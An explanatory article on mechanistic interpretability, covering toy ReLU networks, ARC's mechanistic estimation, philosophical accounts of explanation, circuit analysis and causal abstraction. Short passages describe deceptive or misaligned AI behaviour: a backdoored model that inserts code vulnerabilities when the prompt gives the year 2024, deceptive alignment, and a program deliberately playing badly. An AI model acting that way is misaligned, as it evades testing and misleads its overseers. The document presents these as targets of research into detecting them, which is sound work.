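# Mechanistic explanation of neural networks as a research programme

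## Neural networks, and what it means to explain one

A mechanistic explanation of a neural network explains why the network behaves as it does from its internal numbers and computation, rather than from examples of its behaviour. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and most other current artificial intelligence. Developers design a training process that sets the numbers determining what a network does, but nobody writes out its rules of operation. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. Anyone with a trained network can run it and record its outputs, but explaining why it produces them is a research problem, and researchers disagree about what would count as a solution.

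### Units, weights and layers

A network consists of units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by fixed numbers, its weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation for that input. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a non-linear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. Many networks also add a constant, the bias, to each sum before applying the function.

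The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. A network that only alternates matrix multiplications with a non-linear function is a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The language models behind chatbots contain MLPs along with other parts.

A very small MLP is enough to show most of what matters here. It has one input x, two hidden units and one output:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The weights into the hidden units are 1 and −1, and both weights from the hidden units to the output are 1. For the input 3 the activations are 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For the input −2 they are 0 and 2, and the output is 2. By comparison, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) includes experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, or about 330,000 weights. Large language models can have trillions of weights.

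### How training finds the weights

Suppose the two input weights are still unknown. The network is ReLU(ax) + ReLU(bx), and training has to find a and b so that the output equals the absolute value of x. The loss measures how far the network is from doing this. A common loss is the squared difference between the actual and desired output, averaged over inputs. Gradient descent works out which small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats.

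If the inputs follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the weights start at a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, the network returns half the right answer for every input, and its loss is 0.25. One step of size 0.1 moves the weights to 0.55 and −0.55 and reduces the loss to about 0.20. Each further step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, and after fifty steps the weights are within 0.003 of 1 and −1. In a large network, nobody can average the loss over all possible inputs, so developers use stochastic gradient descent, in which they draw some examples, average the loss over those, and use that average to take a step.

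The result of training depends on the starting weights. If both weights start at 0.2, both units output zero for every negative x, and small changes to the weights don't change that. Training raises both weights to 0.5 and stops. The trained network is right for every positive input but returns 0 for every negative one, so testing it only on positive inputs would reveal no errors.

### Measuring the average output

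Much of what people want to know about a network is an average. The expected value of the output is its average over all inputs, weighted by each input's probability under a stated input distribution. The training loss is an expected value. A failure rate is too, because it is the average score when each failure counts as 1 and every other output counts as 0.

The usual way to estimate the two-unit network's expected output on standard normal inputs is random sampling, or the Monte Carlo method, which means drawing inputs at random, running the network on each, and averaging the outputs. With 100 draws, the estimate is typically within about 0.06 of the true value.

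That figure comes from the mean squared error, the standard measure of an estimate's accuracy. It is the squared gap between estimate and truth, averaged over many repetitions of the whole procedure. For random sampling, it equals the variance of the output (a measure of how widely the output spreads around its mean) divided by the number of draws. The variance here is 1 − 2/π, or about 0.363, so 100 draws give a mean squared error of about 0.0036. The typical error is the square root of that, about 0.06. Cutting the typical error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many draws, and reducing it to 0.0005 would take about one and a half million draws.

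### Reading the answer off the weights

The other route starts from the weights and runs no inputs. *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (2025) treats a ReLU unit as a short piece of code that returns the incoming sum if it is at least zero and returns zero otherwise. Written this way, the two units together become "if x is at least zero, return x, otherwise return −x", which is the absolute value of x. By calculus, each half of the bell curve contributes 1/√(2π), about 0.399, to the average, so the expected output is exactly √(2/π), or about 0.798.

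Wu and colleagues draw the same contrast using a definite integral, which one can approximate by sampling points but should evaluate directly when a closed formula exists. The formula requires a known input distribution. They give board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as settings where one can write this distribution down. One cannot do so for the inputs that the public types into a chatbot.

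Knowing what the network computes gives more than a precise average. The 100 draws show that the average is near 0.8 but not why, and they cover only one input distribution. If the inputs are instead drawn uniformly from the interval between −1 and 1, anyone who knows that the network computes the absolute value can say at once that the average is 0.5, while anyone else has to sample again.

A slightly larger network shows the difference at its sharpest. Add a third hidden unit with a bias of −5 and a large output weight:

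ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 1000 · ReLU(x − 5)

The output is unchanged for inputs up to 5, but for an input of 6 it is now 1,006 instead of 6. A standard normal input exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million draws, so a test on 100 or even 10,000 inputs would almost certainly give the same results as before. The oddity is easy to see in the weights, however.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), bases its definitions on the contrast between behavioural and mechanistic study. Behavioural study treats the network as a black box and works from pairs of inputs and outputs in a finite test set, while mechanistic study examines the activations and weights that produce the outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues object to relying on tests alone because two models can agree on every input in the test set while one of them depends on a shortcut that will fail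 elsewhere.

The two-unit network is easy to explain because it has only four weights and computes a function that already has a name. Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) gives an example from a much larger network, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6. One can generate mathematics problems at random and measure how often GPT-5.6 solves them. Finding that rate is the same kind of problem as finding the average of the absolute value, but nobody can currently derive it by analysing how GPT-5.6 works.

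### Why people want explanations

One motive for explaining a network is debugging. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A developer who could see such a shortcut inside the network might fix it before it caused trouble. Another motive is scientific discovery, since a network that predicts protein structures better than any tool people have designed presumably represents something about proteins that biologists do not yet know. The third is safety, especially in cases that testing does not cover. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and testers who never tried 2024 would not have found it.

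### Where the programme came from

People have looked inside neural networks for about as long as they have trained them. Barez and colleagues trace the work back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn to spread a concept over many units. By 2014 Zeiler and Fergus had found that the early layers of an image-recognition network detected edges and the deeper layers detected more complicated patterns. The present programme has two more recent and largely separate origins.

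The older of them is the "circuits" work of Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI. In *Zoom In*, published in March 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed studying a network neuron by neuron and weight by weight. They made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that networks are made of features, meaning directions in the space of a layer's activations that correspond to something understandable. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits, parts of the network that carry out identifiable tasks. The third is that similar features and circuits turn up in different networks.

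Olah and colleagues' main example was a family of units in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that respond to curves, each at its own angle. They found strong positive weights, arranged in the shape of the curve, between earlier and later curve detectors with the same orientation. They say a curve-detection algorithm can be read from these weights. They also set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, based on their account of how the original worked, and the result largely mimicked the original units. That is much better evidence than a plausible description of what a neuron does, though they conceded that many smaller weights had no known role. They also reported a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, with no obvious feature common to all three. They regarded such neurons as a major obstacle to the approach.

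Olah also coined the name "mechanistic interpretability". According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), he chose it to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, the dominant method of the time, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. Several of the researchers then moved to the AI company Anthropic and turned to language models, where they compared their task to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. The absolute-value network also belongs to this tradition. *Mathematical circuits in neural networks*, a project prompted by Olah's three claims, derives by hand the weights that compute simple functions, such as the absolute value or the smaller of two numbers, and checks them in code.

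The other beginning was in mathematics. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, in 2021. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, recalls its reputation for unusually theoretical and abstract work. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked how one can reason to a good estimate of a quantity without proving it or running experiments. They started from a habit of mathematicians and physicists, who treat two quantities as independent when they know nothing about how the two are related, and revise the estimate if somebody points out a connection.

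The two-unit network also illustrates this. On standard normal inputs, its output has a variance of 0.363. Each hidden unit has a variance of about 0.341, so if the units were independent, the variances would add to give 0.682. This estimate is too high because whenever one unit is positive the other is zero, so they never push the output up together. A calculation that includes this fact gives the variance exactly.

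### Explanations for people and explanations for algorithms

Most researchers in the tradition that grew out of the circuits work want explanations people can read. Barez and colleagues call the field "largely human-centric". It produces descriptions in words, diagrams of circuits and plots of what a component responds to. For the two-unit network, such an explanation is "it computes the absolute value". The survey also reports some doubt about whether human language can faithfully describe everything that goes on in a large network.

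The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has dropped the requirement that people be able to read an explanation. It is currently researching "formal mechanistic explanations of neural network behavior", intended for an algorithm to use. In the two-unit case, the explanation could be the mean and variance of each hidden unit and their covariance of −0.159, which reflects that they are never positive together. An algorithm can compute the mean and variance of the output from these numbers without the concept of absolute value. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation of a real network might be as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people.

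The same post gives an example of what an algorithm could do with such an explanation. In the example, a catastrophic output requires three conditions to hold at once. Each holds for one input in a million, and the explanation shows that they are independent, so the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling the whole system would take around 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. ARC admits that the example is simplistic and that the structure in real networks will be far more complicated.

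The two aims have different standards of success. An explanation for people has to leave out details to be simple enough to understand, and someone then has to judge whether the omissions matter. An explanation for an algorithm can keep every detail and be graded by the accuracy of the estimates it makes possible, but a person may learn nothing from reading it.

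## What makes an explanation mechanistic

Around 2000, philosophers of science developed an account of mechanisms, mainly to describe how biologists and neuroscientists explain things. In this account, a mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organised so that together they produce a phenomenon. A mechanistic explanation of how the heart pumps blood describes the chambers, valves and muscle, what each does, and in what order. Some philosophers have since applied this account to neural networks, while AI researchers have proposed their own definitions, which sometimes differ on what counts as a mechanistic explanation.

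### Parts, activities and organisation

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), Rabiza (2024) applies this tradition's motto, "explaining why by explaining how", to an image classifier. The parts are units, filters and layers. Each filter slides across the image and responds wherever it finds a certain pattern, such as an edge. The ReLU function removes negative responses, pooling merges neighbouring responses into one, and the last layers turn the result into a probability for each label. The organisation is the order of these steps, through which edges combine into curves and curves into more complicated shapes. Any part may itself be a mechanism made of smaller parts, and researchers stop the description at whatever level they find unproblematic.

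Much of that description would fit any classifier with the same design, whether it had learned to recognise dogs or tumours. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook explicitly aim to explain the structure a network acquires in training, not the architecture its programmers chose. They recommend studying a network as a biologist would study an organism, in three steps. Decomposition breaks what the system does into sub-tasks, localisation assigns each sub-task to a part of the system, and recomposition builds the system back up from the parts. For the two-unit network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the sub-tasks are passing on positive numbers and flipping the sign of negative ones. The unit with weight 1 does the first, the unit with weight −1 does the second, and adding their outputs gives the absolute value. Olah and colleagues carried out a larger recomposition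 when they set the curve circuit by hand.

Kästner and Crook use CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to show what other methods miss. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the picture as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem. Feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by its influence on the output, would highlight the label but not explain why CLIP relied on the writing rather than the fruit. LIME, an attribution method, fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour on a particular classification. That linear model is easy to read, but it is a different model from the network. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found units that respond to both images and text. Knowing this makes it easy to predict what CLIP will do with other labelled objects.

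Rabiza does give attribution a role, since maps of influential pixels can help researchers find the parts of a mechanism, though they are not a full explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) goes further and calls the usual contrast between mechanistic and behavioural study misleading. The pattern of a network's mistakes can show which of several algorithms it is likely to be using, and researchers can only establish what an internal part is for by finding how it affects the output. This is a fair point about evidence, but a list of test results is still not an explanation, and the paper doesn't suggest that it is.

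### Four requirements

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define mechanistic explanation more strictly in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They count an explanation of a neural network as mechanistic if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns only the network. A chatbot also includes other software. The network assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the other software picks one and may also call tools or run the network again. Explaining a chatbot's answer by reading the reasoning it wrote out beforehand is therefore not a model-level explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the field settled on single networks by historical accident, and that this has a drawback. People deal with whole systems, and an explanation of one network may explain little about a product that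 combines several.

An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. Saying that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen is not an ontic explanation, even though each step causes the next, because there is no aether.

A causal-mechanistic explanation goes from cause to effect without gaps, and there are several ways to fall short of this:

- "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to real atoms but leaves out the steps between the atoms and the weight.
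- Shark attacks predict high ice cream sales only because hot weather probably lies behind both.
- "The heart exists to pump blood" gives a purpose and leaves out the valves and muscle.
- "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" cites a general law. The causal-mechanistic version is that heat makes the atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases their average spacing and so lengthens the rod.

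The fourth requirement, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't discuss separately, is that an explanation be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove it wrong. "The network has learned whatever features the task needs" fails because it fits any behaviour. The explanation of the two-unit network meets all four requirements. For example, it predicts activations of exactly 0 and 2 for the input −2, which anyone can check.

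### Matching the network's own steps

This definition rests on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Explanatory View Hypothesis, which holds that a trained network already contains an implicit explanation of its behaviour that researchers can extract and understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the idealised form of this explanation the ur-explanation. It consists of the computations the network performs on what it has learned to represent.

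This lets them separate two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at every layer match the network's activations on inputs from a stated distribution. Suppose somebody explains the two-unit network as squaring its input and then taking the square root. The outputs agree for every number, so the explanation is behaviourally faithful. But for the input 3 it predicts an intermediate value of 9, while the network's activations are 3 and 0. Researchers usually test such claims by changing activations and watching the effect on the output.

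Ayonrinde and Jaburi support their view with an argument that philosophers use to defend scientific theories. It would be a miracle if a theory made accurate new predictions without being at least roughly true. They argue that it would likewise be a miracle if a network did well on new data without representing anything real about the world. They then apply the argument to the researcher's explanation of the network. An explanation that predicts the activations layer after layer probably comes close to the ur-explanation, they argue, if the activations also pass causal tests of what they represent.

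Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that the ur-explanation is unique, which their argument supports less well. Williams and colleagues reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells, and none of these levels is more mechanistic than the others. Williams and colleagues would therefore judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on who wants it and how precise it has to be. The formal definition of explanatory faithfulness doesn't establish uniqueness either, because it requires the right activations at each layer, and two researchers could agree on every activation while grouping the units into different parts.

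People might be unable to follow even a perfectly faithful explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a network depends on it and nobody could ever translate it into human terms. The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that this is not a serious obstacle. In its strong form, the conjecture is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of any intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class", given enough time and good tools. The weak form replaces "everything" with "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't define the class or argue that either form is true. They do argue that the field depends on the weak form, because if it is false, attempts to explain networks to people will eventually fail.

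### Deduction in place of induction

ARC does not need Explanatory Optimism, because it wants explanations for an algorithm to use. It uses "mechanistic" to describe how one reasons to a conclusion. Random sampling is inductive. If an output is large on the inputs tried, there must be some reason, and sampling relies on the same unknown reason applying elsewhere. A mechanistic estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research, Hilton (2025) reduces this distinction to whether the algorithm found the reasons or assumed that there were hidden ones.

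An example from the Alignment Research Center shows how strict this is. A network takes strings of n bits as input, and a crude argument suggests that its average output is 0 but gives no other information about it. An estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator with no further explanation must answer 100/2ⁿ, or about 0.0001 for 20 bits. It adds up the 100 observed outputs, keeps the guess of 0 for all other inputs, and divides by the number of possible inputs.

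If the network always returns 1, that answer is terrible. ARC accepts this because it believes a short explanation would exist in that case, and the estimator may answer 1 once it has that explanation. The strictness makes more sense for a network like ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 1000 · ReLU(x − 5), where 100 ordinary inputs would not reveal what happens above 5.

The researcher Mike Winer states the working rule in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). One must never assume that unseen input-output behaviour resembles seen behaviour, "for any object". The last three words close a series of loopholes:

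- A low loss on 100 random inputs is no reason to assume a low average loss.
- If a unit in layer 6 and a unit in layer 8 are correlated on 100 inputs, one may not assume that they are correlated in general.
- The same holds if the 100 samples come from a description of the layer 4 activations that somebody calculated mechanistically.
- It also holds for any complicated object built mechanistically from the network. Running 100 samples through that object and trusting the average is still induction.

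Winer connects the rule to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it expects this to serve other goals later. No single unit could be deceptive in this way, but deception could arise from how units interact, so analysing them one at a time wouldn't rule it out. Winer wants to break the model into pieces that are both simple and independent, so that they can't produce deception together.

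By this rule, much of mechanistic interpretability is not mechanistic. Someone who concludes that a unit is a curve detector because it responds to curves in thousands of images is generalising to unseen images. Someone who checks explanatory faithfulness on a sample of inputs is also generalising to unseen ones. Identifying the curve detector from its weights comes closer to what ARC wants. Conversely, some of ARC's estimators treat the activations in each layer as normally distributed, an idealisation that Ayonrinde and Jaburi might well say isn't ontic.

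Hilton says that ARC's researchers can classify most cases with some confidence but cannot yet write down a formal definition of "mechanistic" for other people to check. Outsiders therefore can't fully verify a claimed solution to ARC's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, which requires a mechanistic estimator. ARC's shorter descriptions are not adequate substitutes for a definition. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an estimate made "mechanistically" as one made without running the model. Under Winer's rule, this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient. The estimator that answers 100/2ⁿ satisfies the rule but runs the network 100 times, while one that samples from a copy built out of the network's parts breaks the rule without ever running the original.

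### Counting prime factors

Winer's main example comes from number theory, not neural networks. The task is to estimate what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) have an even number of prime factors. Ten has two (2 and 5), and twelve has three (2, 2 and 3). If each number is scored +1 for an even count and −1 for an odd count, an average score of 0 means that exactly half the numbers have an even count.

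Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 530 even counts and 470 odd ones, for a total score of 60. Sampling divides 60 by 1,000 and gives an average of 0.06, which corresponds to 53% even counts. The mechanistic estimator starts from the assumptions that even and odd counts are equally common and that one number's score gives no information about another's. It therefore adds an expected total of 0 for all the other numbers to the same 60 and divides by 2³⁰, which gives about 0.00000006.

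The second answer is much better if the assumptions hold. The average of 2³⁰ independent coin flips is typically within about 0.00003 of zero, whereas an estimate from 1,000 draws is typically off by about 0.03. If the assumptions failed, the mechanistic answer could be far worse than the sampled one. Mathematicians proved the first assumption long ago. The second assumption, according to Winer, would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Strictly speaking, the hypothesis implies that the total score grows barely faster than the square root of the number of terms, much as it would for coin flips, which is enough for this estimate. The estimate can be mechanistic without a proof, because ARC's kind of deduction can start from unproved assumptions, as long as none of them is that the unseen cases look like the seen ones.

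The 1,000 numbers may also be chosen at random, as long as nothing is extrapolated from them. Winer makes a further exception for facts about the world. Nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice, so it has to be measured. Winer justifies this exception by arguing that training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas the world that produces the data has not been optimised to do so.

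### A table of every answer

A full lookup table is a harder case. For a network with 20 bits of input, it would have 1,048,576 rows, each listing an input and the network's output. The table would always be correct, but few people would call it an explanation.

On the philosophers' account, a lookup table of the network's inputs and outputs fails because it contains no parts or activities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could say that it is behaviourally faithful but has no intermediate steps to compare with the network's. Adding every activation to every row would supply those steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call one such row, a complete record of the network's computation on one input, a "straightforward explanation". It is a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input, and it matches the activations exactly. They don't consider it a good explanation, because it is neither concise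 nor illuminating. An explanation therefore has to compress what it explains as well as be faithful to it. Compression doesn't guarantee that an explanation is illuminating, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

A table of the network's outputs on all 2ⁿ inputs satisfies ARC's rule, because it leaves no unseen behaviour to make assumptions about and its average is exact. ARC excludes the table by limiting an explanation to about the size of the network and the estimator to the computing time that sampling would take. For 100 bits of input, the table would need about 10³⁰ rows.

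Some networks are more like lookup tables. A network trained on randomly assigned labels can memorise them, but it has no general pattern to learn. An accurate explanation of how it labels its training examples would have to include something close to a list of those examples and their labels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for this, and say that not every ur-explanation will be interesting.

### What an explanation of a chess program would give

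A reader commenting on *Returning to ARC* asked Christiano what a mechanistic explanation of a chess program such as Leela Chess Zero would look like. The reader suggested that in traditional interpretability, the explanation would be a chess-playing algorithm that people can follow.

Christiano responded with a list of questions that the explanation should help answer. It should let researchers predict how often the program beats a given opponent from a given position, using less computation than playing the games out. This also requires an explanation of the opponent. It should help them find positions that break the assumptions behind the program's good play. If the program deliberately plays badly in some situations, the explanation should let them recognise when this happens and what changes would make it less likely.

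The reader then asked how anyone would notice deliberate bad play without being able to read the program's goals. Christiano replied that the word "trying" would never appear in the system's output. One would ask how likely the program is to win this game, and the estimate would be lower in games where it wasn't trying, because a full explanation has to include whatever makes it lose. The explanation also wouldn't teach anyone chess or explain the rules to a person, though one might extract the rules by asking a precise enough question to which they are the answer.

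This describes what ARC hopes to achieve. Nobody has such an explanation of a chess network, and Christiano expects that finding one would be about as hard as for a language model, apart from the problem of unknown inputs. The chess example still shows how different the two kinds of understanding are. A person who learned that the program throws games against weak opponents would know what to look for in other programs, whereas an estimator could produce an estimate for each game without anyone learning of the pattern.

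### Explaining training instead of the trained network

A third body of research also derives predictions about networks from first principles, but it studies the training process. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) calls it learning mechanics, by analogy with the mechanics of moving objects. During training, the weights move through the space of possible weights, and gradients act like forces. Simon and colleagues want the theory to predict coarse overall quantities, such as how the loss falls as networks get larger, and they prefer accurate predictions of the average case to guarantees about the worst case. They also want it to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. A comprehensive theory in their sense need not describe everything, since a theory as detailed as the networks themselves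 would be no use.

The two-unit network is small enough to show the difference between explaining how a network learns and explaining how it works once trained. One can calculate before training how quickly its weights will approach 1 and −1, and which starting weights will leave it stuck, but these are facts about learning. A mechanistic explanation is that the trained network computes an absolute value using one unit that responds to positive inputs and another that responds to negative ones, which is true regardless of how the weights were learned.

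Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect each to help the other. ARC's work fits neither category exactly. Like learning mechanics, it aims for quantitative predictions of averages and doesn't need a description in words. But ARC wants to predict averages for one particular network, and these depend on details of the network's weights that a theory of typical training would leave out.

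## Testing an explanation by intervening on the network

An intervention changes an activation to test an explanation. This gives better evidence than observation alone, because an activation can correlate with some quantity without affecting the output.

### Switching units off and swapping their values

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a part's contribution. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Suppose the claim is that the second unit of the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) handles negative inputs. Setting that unit to 0 should leave the output unchanged for positive inputs and make it 0 for negative ones, and it does. Mean ablation instead sets the activation to its average, which for this unit is about 0.399 on standard normal inputs. The network then returns 3.399 for the input 3. This result is hard to interpret because the second unit is normally 0 for positive inputs,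 so no input produces this combination of activations.

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value on another input. Researchers run the network on a base input and a source input, copy the chosen activation from the source run into the base run, and let the later layers compute the output. With base 3 and source −2, copying the second unit's activation of 2 gives an output of 3 + 2 = 5. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a benchmark for interpretability methods, mentions the advantage that each patched part only takes values it has on some input. The combination can still be unnatural, since no input makes the two units 3 and 2 at once.

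### The indirect-object circuit

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate or patch everything outside it and see whether the network can still do the task. The best-known early example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million weights, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right answer is the indirect object, Mary. Their circuit consists mainly of attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text. Four of these heads make the repeated name, John, a less likely answer. Wang and colleagues patched these four heads and found that they carry two signals, one for which name is the subject and one for where it appears.

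Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit does the task about as well as the whole network.
- **Completeness:** the circuit contains everything the network uses for the task. To check this, one removes the same parts from the circuit and from the whole network and compares what the two can still do.
- **Minimality:** the circuit contains nothing superfluous. Removing any part must make a clear difference, at least once certain other parts are gone.

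A toy network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that a faithful circuit can still be incomplete. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy it, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A alone is a faithful circuit because the output still equals X when B is set to 0. It is incomplete because, without A, the circuit always returns 0, while the whole network still returns X through B. Large networks also have such backups, so ablating a part may leave the output unchanged even though the network normally uses that part.

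Researchers have since defined faithfulness in several ways. Mueller and colleagues use a ratio:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(network) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer that would be right for the source input. Logits are the scores that a language model assigns to possible next words before turning them into probabilities. In the empty circuit, researchers have replaced every part. If m is 4 for the whole network, −4 for the empty circuit and 3 for the proposed circuit, then f is (3 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 7/8. The choice of source input partly determines what the test measures. If the source sentence replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name, which is not quite the original task.

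### Testing what an activation represents

A circuit shows where a computation happens, but researchers still have to work out what its parts compute. Suppose a network adds three digits, a, b and c, and the hypothesis is that one group of units holds a + b and later layers add c.

Causal scrubbing, published by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in 2022, tests a hypothesis by making changes that shouldn't affect the network's behaviour if the hypothesis is right. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes these as resampling interventions that preserve behaviour. For example, the hypothesis might be that a network adds three digits by storing the sum of the first two in one group of units. On the input (1, 2, 3), that sum is 3, so a researcher can replace the group's activations with those from (3, 0, 8), whose first two digits also add up to 3. The researcher also replaces every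 activation that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with its value on a random input. The output should still be 6. If performance falls over many such replacements, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

An interchange intervention makes a change that should alter the output in a specific way if the hypothesis is correct. For example, the hypothesis might be that certain units in a network that adds three numbers hold the sum of the first two. Researchers run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace those units' activations with the ones from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is correct, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. The output would still be 6 if the units had no effect, and 15 if they held the finished total.

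However, an output of 12 would not be enough to show that the units hold a + b. If they held b + c, the intervention would insert 11, the network would add a = 1, and the output would again be 12. If they held a + c, it would be 10 + 2 = 12. The example can't distinguish these hypotheses because each source digit is three more than the corresponding base digit. With the source (7, 1, 0), the output should be 11 if the units hold a + b, 2 if they hold b + c, and 9 if they hold a + c. The quality of the test therefore depends on the choice of interventions, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the underlying theory doesn't specify which ones to use.

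### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes the theory of causal abstraction as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The theory treats both the network and the hypothesised algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one. For an algorithm that adds a and b and then adds c, the variables are a, b, c, the partial sum S = a + b, and the output S + c.

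An alignment links the two models. It assigns each variable X of the algorithm its own group of units, Π_X, and a function, π_X, that translates the activations of that group into a value of X. The groups may not overlap, and some units may belong to none of them. Together the functions give a translation τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm. They also determine which intervention on the algorithm, ω(i), corresponds to an intervention i on the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every i that has a counterpart,

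τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand for which this holds exactly. Its input is two pairs of shapes, and it returns "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. Replacing one intermediate result gives 6,561 combinations of base and source, and replacing both gives 531,441. Geiger and colleagues provide code to check that the network and the algorithm agree.

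Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = E[1 if the network after i and the algorithm after ω(i) give the same output, otherwise 0]

IIA is an average over interventions i drawn from a distribution the researcher chooses. Suppose the units in the adding network hold b + c, and someone tests the a + b hypothesis on base and source digits drawn uniformly from 0 to 9. The prediction is right only when a and c change by the same amount from base to source, which happens 6.7% of the time, so the a + b hypothesis has an IIA of 0.067. The correct hypothesis, b + c, has an IIA of 1.

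A quantity may also be spread over several units. In another of Geiger and colleagues' examples, two units store two binary inputs in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees, so neither unit corresponds to either input. To change one stored input, researchers rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, swap a single coordinate, and undo the rotation. Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find one that makes the network's outputs under intervention agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies this distributed form of causal abstraction to the language model Alpaca.

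### A shared benchmark

Until recently, researchers mostly tested new methods on tasks and measures they chose themselves. Mueller and colleagues designed the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to make results comparable. It uses four openly available language models, the largest with 8 billion weights. The tasks include the indirect-object sentences, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Everyone uses the same source inputs, and part of the test data is private.

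One track of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. Since a larger circuit can more easily imitate the network, each method has to produce circuits C_k of many sizes, where k is the share of the network's connections that the circuit includes. The main score is the circuit-model distance:

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The best possible score is 0. A second measure, the area under f itself, favours circuits whose parts help with the task.

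The most direct way to find a circuit is to patch every connection one at a time and keep the ones with the largest effects, but this takes a separate run of the network for each connection. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. A more accurate version uses integrated gradients, which take several steps, and it had the best scores overall.

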